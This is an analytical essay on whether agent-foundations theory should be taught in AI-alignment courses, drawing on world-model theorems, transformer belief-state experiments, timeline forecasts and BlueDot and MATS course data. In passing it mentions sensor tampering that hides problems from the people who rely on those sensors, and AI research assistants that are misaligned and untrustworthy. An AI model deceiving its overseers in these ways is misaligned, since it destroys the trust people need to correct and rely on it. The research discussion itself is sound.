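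The sceptical argument starts from the fact that developers don't write down an AI's beliefs, goals or rule for choosing. They set up a network with a huge number of adjustable values, and a training process changes those values until the network does well on its examples. Nothing in this process guarantees that the network will have a utility function or a list of hypotheses, so a proof about agents with those parts applies to a network only if someone shows that the network has them too, at least approximately. For example, the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it looks for proofs about its own program, and nobody has shown that a language model chooses its words that way. Sceptics conclude that until someone shows that networks have the parts the theory assumes, students will learn more about networks by studying them directly.

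The EA Forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude tricks and intuition, and expects people to align such systems in the same way. This objection was aimed at Paul Christiano's mathematical research, not MIRI's, but it applies at least as well to work that starts further from trained networks. However, the historical record is mostly about making systems more capable, where developers can see a failure and try again. It is weaker evidence about failures that people might not notice or survive.

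### Wentworth's reply

In December 2024, Wentworth offered another explanation for why so few researchers work on theory. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he thinks most alignment researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on over problems that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

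He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Funders can't easily measure whether Bob's work makes anyone safer, but they can see that he has made progress on something.

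Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after a year funders keep only those who have a result. If one in ten succeeds on the hard problems and eight in ten on the easy ones, 5 people remain on the hard problems and 40 on the easy ones. This would happen whichever problems mattered more. Wentworth accepts that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones. His model therefore weakens the case for following the majority of researchers but doesn't show that the majority is wrong.

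He thinks individuals also avoid hard problems before any funder sees their work. His third character, Carol, realises that tampering with sensors could hide a problem from the people who rely on them. She wonders briefly whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies her choice, for example by saying that her work will make near-term AI safe enough to solve the rest.

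Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He says most newcomers have come through university effective altruism clubs and are typical science and engineering undergraduates from typical universities. He thinks people need roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which he saw starting to happen at the ILIAD conference. He had tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

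This conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants agent foundations back in introductory courses. If Wentworth is right, a week on the subject would do little for most undergraduates, because they couldn't yet use it. Wentworth would look for beginners who could use the theory, whereas BlueDot's organisers left it out of their beginners' course.

A later reviewer of the post objected that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because a problem that is twice as important is a worse choice for a researcher who is a tenth as likely to solve it. The reviewer also said that Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS participants. The review cited a comment by Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If Gao is right, Wentworth could be right about the average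 alignment project without having found anything unusual about the field.

Another reviewer found the account of recruitment and avoidance insightful, but doubted that researchers should always work directly on the largest problem. The reviewer thought people with well-developed judgment can also do great work by following their curiosity, and preferred to think of alignment as a science that seeks deep understanding. A teacher who agreed might teach agent foundations for its ideas, without asking students to believe that survival depends on it.

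In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Vanessa Kosoy raised a point that Wentworth had left out. She wrote that MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach would fail. She considers the subject's broad goals essential to any serious approach to alignment. If she is right about this history, some newcomers have rejected the theory because one organisation lost hope, which is weak evidence about research programs that differ from MIRI's as much as hers does.

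Wentworth did not try to convince people who think existing work addresses the right problems, and referred them to earlier posts for those arguments. The missing link between the theory and neural networks needs a different kind of support.

### World models in capable agents

One way to connect the theory to deep learning is to prove that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain structure, however developers built it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have a world model, meaning knowledge of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

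Their agent can see the whole state of a finite world and can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of its actions' outcomes never change. Its goals have up to *n* steps, and some can be achieved in either of two ways. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, if the best possible agent would repair a machine 80 per cent of the time, this one must repair it at least 72 per cent of the time.

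An observer can work out what such an agent has learned by watching it choose between goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether to aim for at most *k* openings or for more than *k*. If it picks "more than 29" when *k* is 29, but "at most 30" when *k* is 30, it is acting as if the lever works about 30 per cent of the time.

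Richens and colleagues proved that the error in a probability *P* recovered from the agent's choices is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the limit shrinks as the agent masters longer goals:

| Steps in the longest goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 |

Even with δ = 0.5, the limit at 1,001 steps is only about 0.032, so an agent that often fails at long tasks must still know its world well. But the result doesn't hold for an agent that optimizes only for the next moment. Such an agent can choose the better of two levers without knowing how often either works, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover useful probabilities from its choices.

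They also trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell at about the rate expected from the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem answers part of the sceptical argument because it doesn't depend on how a network works inside or assume that the agent has consistent preferences. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, assume consistency and then assign the agent beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that this method might assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the beliefs it assigns don't show what the agent has learned.

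Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that it helps with alignment. The researchers chose the agent's goals, so the theorem gives no way to discover the goals of a system that has learned its own. It shows that the agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The agent is also outside its world, like the robot in Ngo's exercise on partially observable decision processes, so the theorem doesn't address Demski and Garrabrant's questions about an agent that must model itself.

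Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see everything. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi requires good performance only on average across tasks. He treats the agent's decisions as bets between two outcomes and shows that an agent that seldom bets badly must distinguish situations that lead to different futures. An agent that can't see the whole world also needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs. Nayebi calls these results selection theorems, which is also the name of Wentworth's program, listed by Ngo as optional reading in Alignment 201.

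### Belief states in transformers

A theorem about choices doesn't show where a network stores its knowledge. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) looked inside transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They used computational mechanics to work out what an ideal predictor would believe, then checked whether the network had learned the same beliefs.

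One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the next digit is the random one. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next.

| Digits seen | Belief about the next digit | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
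|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random one | ½ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Equally likely the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | ½ | ¾ |

Both beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after it. A network that stored only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference.

In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from another machine, with three hidden states. Any belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs of an ideal observer of this machine form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the network's last layer after each input. They then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of those numbers that matched the ideal beliefs, and found one that showed the fractal.

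A fitting method can sometimes create the pattern it is meant to detect, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the view on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another machine had 36 possible belief states, many with identical forecasts for the next symbol. The researchers could not find these beliefs in the last layer but found them by combining all the layers. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had learned more about the future than its training in next-symbol prediction directly required.

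Later researchers have tried to explain how networks build these patterns. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes some departures from ideal updating to attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the approach to agents that interact.

These experiments offer the sceptic a case where a theory of ideal reasoning predicted an unexpected structure in a trained network. But the researchers could calculate every ideal belief only because they wrote the machines, and nobody has such a description of the world behind ordinary text. The machines are also simple enough for a network to learn in full, which avoids Demski and Garrabrant's problem of reasoning about a world too large to represent. The networks only predict and don't have to choose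 actions, so the experiments don't show what goals a network would pursue.

How much credit agent foundations deserves is also debatable. Hoogland listed computational mechanics separately from it, and *Beliefs in feedback* traces the same idea of a belief state to control theory in 1965 and later to reinforcement learning. Students who want to extend these results need probability, linear algebra and practice in training small networks, which are all in Wentworth's study guide, but they don't need Löb's theorem. The evidence therefore gives more support for teaching theories of learning and prediction than for teaching decision theory or self-trust, the subjects furthest from current experiments.

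A successful prediction about a large model would do more to change a sceptic's mind. For example, researchers could use the theory to predict how a deployed system will fail, where ordinary testing had missed the problem. Defenders should become less confident if the predicted structures appear only in small artificial worlds, or if people keep aligning stronger systems by trial and error, including on tasks where nobody can check the answers directly.

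### How much time a student has

Even if everyone agreed that the theory describes neural networks, people could still disagree about whether there is time for it. Wentworth needed five to six years for most of the subjects on his list, and the EA Forum commenter who defended BlueDot's decision thought agent foundations was less urgent if advanced AI was coming soon.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, the AI must outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical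 occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These dates show how much depends on the forecast, though none of them is the date when a human theorist stops being useful. The table shows how much time someone who started studying in October 2026 would have left for research.

| Forecast | After one year of study | After five years of study |
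|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 10 months | None |
| October 2032 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 2050 | About 23 years | About 19 years |

A student who thinks the three dates equally likely can expect about nine and a half years of research after the short course of study, and six and a half after the long one. Most of this time comes from the 2050 forecast. If the student rules out that date, the averages fall to about three years after the short course and six months after the long one.

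Extra years, however, are little use to someone who hasn't learned enough to do the work. If Wentworth is right that the hard problems require years of preparation, a student who expects AI by 2032 has few good options in theoretical research. A physicist who already has most of the background could start much sooner. Short timelines therefore strengthen Wentworth's case for recruiting physicists over training undergraduates, and weaken the case for a long syllabus.

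### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

This calculation assumes that people have to finish the research themselves. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that they could instead pass it on to AI systems. Future systems may be able to complete research that would take people decades, but the better people already understand the problem, the better they can direct those systems. Even an unfinished theory would help people specify what the AI should work on, so they would rely less on its own judgment. He thinks this argument matters particularly for agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and control have more plausible uses in the short term.

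Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, replied that short timelines probably still make such research about ten times less useful. He doubted that current agent foundations work is even heading in the right direction, and warned that AI systems could entrench a mistaken theory. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

Even if two people accept the same tenfold discount, they could advise a student differently because they disagree about how likely a short timeline is. In an invented example, a theoretical project is worth 100 units if people have time to finish it and 10 if they must leave it to AI, while an experimental project is worth 40 either way. If the chance of a short timeline is 50%, the theoretical project is worth 55 on average and is the better choice. If it is 80%, the theoretical project is worth 28 and the experimental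 one is better. The two are equal when the chance is two-thirds.

Other commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked who would tell the AI systems to work on the theory. Nikola Jurkovic thought that AI companies' leaders, or AI systems they trusted, would have to choose it, so theorists should build their credibility now. Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to nearly the best models, which outside researchers could use. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop offering their best models to the public once these became very useful for cyberwarfare, and that a 90-day delay could leave outsiders far behind if progress sped up.

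Handing the research to AI also conflicts with one of the criteria Soares and Fallenstein used to choose MIRI's topics, which was that a problem should be unsafe to delegate to AI systems. Another commenter, Haiku, made a similar objection to Nesov, saying that the AI people would want as a research assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. Nesov's plan needs people who can check the AI's work, and some of them would need to know the theory well.

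AI systems that are good at mathematics make some of a theorist's skills less scarce and others more valuable. Software can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't establish that a definition of "agent" or "goal" captures what people care about. So students may gain less from learning to write routine proofs, which RAISE taught, and more from practice in turning an idea into a precise claim, as in Wentworth's conjecture workshop. This is difficult for teachers because people often learn to judge definitions by working through proofs. Jurkovic also thought there might be a period when AI agents could carry out research but not manage it, and companies would want human experts to supervise them. A student who finished training during that period could be very useful, though the period might be short.

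Researchers could test part of Nesov's argument now by giving an AI system an open problem in agent foundations, once with the past decade's unfinished work on it and once with only standard textbooks, and asking experts to judge the results blind. Nesov's case for training theorists under short timelines would be much weaker if the unfinished work made little difference. A large improvement would give sceptics who expect AI soon a reason to support some theoretical training.

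## What course data show about who learns from this material

People who agree that agent foundations is worth learning can still disagree about whether to teach it to everyone in a short compulsory unit, list it as optional reading, or spend months on it with a few people in a specialist program. BlueDot Impact has published detailed data on its alignment course, but mostly for rounds after it removed agent foundations. Data on specialist programs rarely separate theorists from other researchers.

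### Ratings, attendance and projects

In BlueDot's March 2024 round, the first without agent foundations, participants rated the readings in an online course hub, and BlueDot's meeting software recorded who joined each session. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. It also reports that attendance at the last learning session, before the project phase, was 74 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the 2023 course, and that 36 per cent of participants submitted a project, compared with 17 per cent in 2023.

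The next round began in June 2024. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that half of the participants submitted a project and that 56 per cent of the submissions were high-quality. Attendance at the last learning session was 67 per cent. Jones puts the March figure at 71 per cent instead of 74, without explaining the difference, so attendance fell by either four points or seven. Jones suspects that the drop was caused by an extra session, which made the course a week longer.

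| Round | Attended last learning session | Submitted a project | High-quality share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | Not given |
| March 2024 | 74% or 71% | 36% | 42% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% |

Jones treats these figures as proxies for BlueDot's goal, which is for more people to have the motivation, skills and context to do useful work. Progress towards that goal is hard to measure and slow to appear. Ratings are a particularly weak proxy because they measure whether people liked a text, not what they could do with it. The scores for later readings also come mainly from people who stayed on the course.

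Projects are closer to actual research. Jones concluded that the June participants had learned the main techniques well, but that most had improved only from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones. That skill matters at least as much in agent foundations, where ideas are harder to test.

In June, the readings for the interpretability session had the highest ratings of any session, but the session also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the readings very hard. In March, many participants named it among the sessions they enjoyed most, though some people in less technical groups struggled with it. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to keep a subject out of a first course, although it probably helped that participants could explore the inside of a real model during this session.

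### Why the rise doesn't count against agent foundations

Attendance rose by about 30 points between 2023 and March 2024, when BlueDot removed its agent foundations unit. But the unit was optional in 2023, so removing it could directly affect only the groups that would have chosen it.

The 2023 figure is also uncertain. The 44 per cent is BlueDot Impact's best estimate, and BlueDot acknowledges that at the start of that year it wasn't tracking attendance or whether students did the readings, and that self-reports were patchy. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) notes the lack of attendance data for any earlier alignment course. If the true figure was 55 per cent, attendance rose by 19 points instead of 30.

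BlueDot had meanwhile changed almost everything else. It redesigned the readings and exercises and added activities such as trying to break real AI models. It began using AI to help score applications, and it built a tool that let people switch groups when they couldn't make their usual session. The tool received 1,052 requests. Software removed people who missed two sessions in a row, though a bug made it also remove some who hadn't. BlueDot also offered small grants for projects for the first time.

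BlueDot's October 2023 course on pandemics suggests how much difference such changes can make. About 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology took part. According to Jones, 62 per cent attended the last learning session and 25 per cent submitted a project. The comparison is rough because the audience was different, but BlueDot had already reached an attendance rate 18 points above its 2023 estimate in a course unrelated to agents.

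The project submission rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent between the March and June 2024 rounds, neither of which taught agent foundations. Jones wasn't sure why, but thought it might be because BlueDot had kept groups together for the project phase and given them templates, examples and regular check-ins. BlueDot also recruited judges more formally in June, so the figures for project quality may partly reflect different judges.

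BlueDot doesn't appear to have published ratings of the 2023 agent foundations unit itself, which would be more useful. At the start of that year, the course was on a static web page, and BlueDot couldn't track how students used the readings. Any ratings would have come from groups that chose the unit, so they would probably overstate how much other participants would have liked it.

### What an optional list does to a subject

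Organisers who cut a subject can keep some of it as optional reading, as Ngo did in 2022 with Soares's defence of MIRI's approach. In March 2024, Jones found that optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers, which would be about 7 per cent of a 300-person course.

Jones cautioned that those 20 people might be the most engaged participants, whom BlueDot should support, and that others might have read the texts but not marked them as finished because they weren't compulsory.

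The 20 may be unusually engaged, and if only a few people need to learn agent foundations, they could be enough, provided they include the people who would be good at it. But a list of titles mostly attracts people who already have some idea of what they want to read, and a reader couldn't tell from the title "Embedded Agents" that the text includes a puzzle about money.

An optional text also lacks much of what participants valued about the course, because a group can't discuss a text that only one member has read. In the survey at the end of the March round, half of the responses mentioned the group discussions, both for what people learned and for the pressure to keep up.

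Jones excluded optional texts from the count if they had once been core or if an exercise directly referred to them, because they would have skewed the result. This suggests that an exercise can get more people to read a text without making it compulsory. For example, participants could try to explain why the agent takes the five-dollar bill, using "Embedded Agents" for help. That would take less time than a full unit and give people a reason to open the text.

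Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on core readings. This makes sense for the course, but optional subjects will probably be maintained less as a result. MIRI's research guide is an example of a reading list that nobody had time to maintain.

### Where participants went next

For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact staff looked up the 342 people they had offered places in 2022. They estimated that 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. Of the additional 105, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of these 20 would not have entered the field without the course. It thinks the course helped the other 85, who already wanted to enter, find suitable work sooner.

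The core reading for that round included about half an hour of agent foundations. But BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 123 went into theory, or whether the reading influenced that choice.

The data from MATS, the mentored research program, have a similar gap. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 78 per cent of the 72 alumni who described their careers were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. These 72 were 46 per cent of the alumni of the first four programs, so the share among all alumni of those programs could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were still working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all the others were.

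MATS didn't divide these results by research area, so they don't show how many alumni work on agent foundations, but some respondents' remarks show that they care about the theory. One was doing "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, and another thought they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations without MATS. A third was trying to break neural networks into parts, hoping this would eventually let research on agent foundations start properly.

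MATS could probably produce a breakdown. *MATS mentor selection* shows that it sorted mentors for its winter 2024–25 program into five tracks, one of which was "agency". It has also counted applicants by track. The following figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis:

| Stage | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
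| Reached the final stage | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 |

Nearly a third of the 2,203 applicants ticked the box for theory, two years after BlueDot stopped teaching agent foundations. Ticking a box takes little commitment, but people evidently still hear about theoretical research.

MATS made 126 offers in total, including 36 to applicants who had selected theory. Applicants could select several tracks, and the theory and empirical columns add up to 143 offers, so at least 17 of the 36 had selected both. Some of them may have gone on to do experiments, so MATS may have gained fewer than 36 theorists. "Theory" may also cover work outside agent foundations.

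Counts of the whole field don't help much either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there are 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. It lists MIRI under agent foundations with 10 and gives 2024 as the year it closed, which presumably refers to MIRI's technical research, since MIRI still exists. A count by organisation can also miss independent researchers, who have done much of the work in this field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers more of the research, but its authors say they aren't specialists in most of it and spent only about two hours on each entry.

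Even an accurate count wouldn't show how these people learned the subject. There seems to be no published survey of how researchers in agent foundations entered the field, which leaves only a few personal accounts, such as Garrabrant's admission that he had read almost none of the books on MIRI's list.

### Selection and teaching

A program's success rate depends on whom it admits as well as what it teaches. Suppose a specialist program takes 25 people, 15 of whom would have become theorists anyway, and its teaching produces one more. Then 64 per cent of its participants become theorists. Suppose a compulsory week reaches 300 people, three of whom would have become theorists anyway, and produces six more. Its rate is only 3 per cent, but it has added six times as many theorists to the field. These numbers are invented, but no published figures rule out either case.

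MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later evaluations. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those evaluations. A coding test predicted who would get in, but not how highly mentors would rate fellows' work.

Applications are therefore a limited guide to how well people will do. Teaching doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because evaluations also depend on luck, the match between fellow and mentor, and how generous the mentor is. Mentors also evaluated only the people MATS had admitted, and applications might have predicted much more if the weakest applicants had taken part too.

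Doing more kinds of AI safety activity doesn't seem to help applicants much. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted the kinds of activity, such as courses and research programs, that each applicant reported. When an applicant ranked by a mentor's team is compared with one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher count 52.5 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The count doesn't distinguish a demanding program from an easy one, and a fault in the form made the answers about particular courses unreliable. So these data can't show whether applicants who had studied agent foundations did better.

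Programs can also help people's careers without making them better researchers. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said the program had improved their research or technical skills. But 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

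### A comparison that could separate them

A contributor to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests following participants in several training programs over time. This would fill many of the gaps, but the programs take different people. The same contributor says that a program called SPAR accepted about 300 applicants in one round, around three times as many as MATS, and is easier to expand because it can run remotely and take part-timers. If MATS alumni later did better research, the study couldn't show whether MATS had taught them more. Comparing successive rounds of one program has the same problem, since MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* attributes part of the change in later results to changes in who applies.

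Random assignment would solve this. An introductory course could assign its discussion groups by lottery to one of three versions:

- a compulsory week on agent foundations;
- a different week, with the agent foundations texts on the optional list;
- the same different week, with no agent foundations texts.

Everything else, including the software and facilitator training, would stay the same. The organisers would then find out how many people in each version went on to study the theory.

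This would take a lot of participants. Suppose 5 per cent of people continue with agent foundations without the compulsory week and 10 per cent do so with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each version is about:

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

Comparing two of the versions would therefore take about 860 people, two and a half times as many as BlueDot accepted in 2022. The number needed would actually be higher because members of a group influence one another. BlueDot could reach that number by combining several rounds, provided it didn't redesign the course in between.

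For a specialist program, the lottery would have to come after selection. Mentors could name more suitable applicants than they had room for, admit the clear favourites, and draw lots among those they considered about equally good. Those who lost the draw would show what similar applicants achieve without the program. In 2026, mentors' teams at MATS ranked 75 applicants who had selected theory, and 36 of them received offers. Even if a lottery had decided all of those offers, a group this small would reliably reveal only a large effect, of roughly 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a smaller one would require several years of results.

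Both studies also need a measure of whether people can do the work. Participants could try to find a hidden flaw in a new definition of "agent", or turn an informal argument into a precise conjecture. Researchers would mark the answers without knowing who had taken which course. Participants would do these tasks at the end and again a year or two later, since a good result straight after a course may not last.

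Getting everyone to reply is difficult, but according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 retrospective*, the organisers of a summer course on machine learning safety got answers from every graduate by making the survey a condition of receiving the stipend. They kept the survey anonymous by having students confirm in a separate form that they had completed it. A study of teaching would also have to pay the people who dropped out or lost the lottery, because otherwise it would again measure only those who stayed.

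If the compulsory week and the optional list led the same number of people to continue, organisers would have little reason to require the week. If applicants who lost the lottery did as well two years later as those who won, the specialist program would mostly be selecting theorists who didn't need it.
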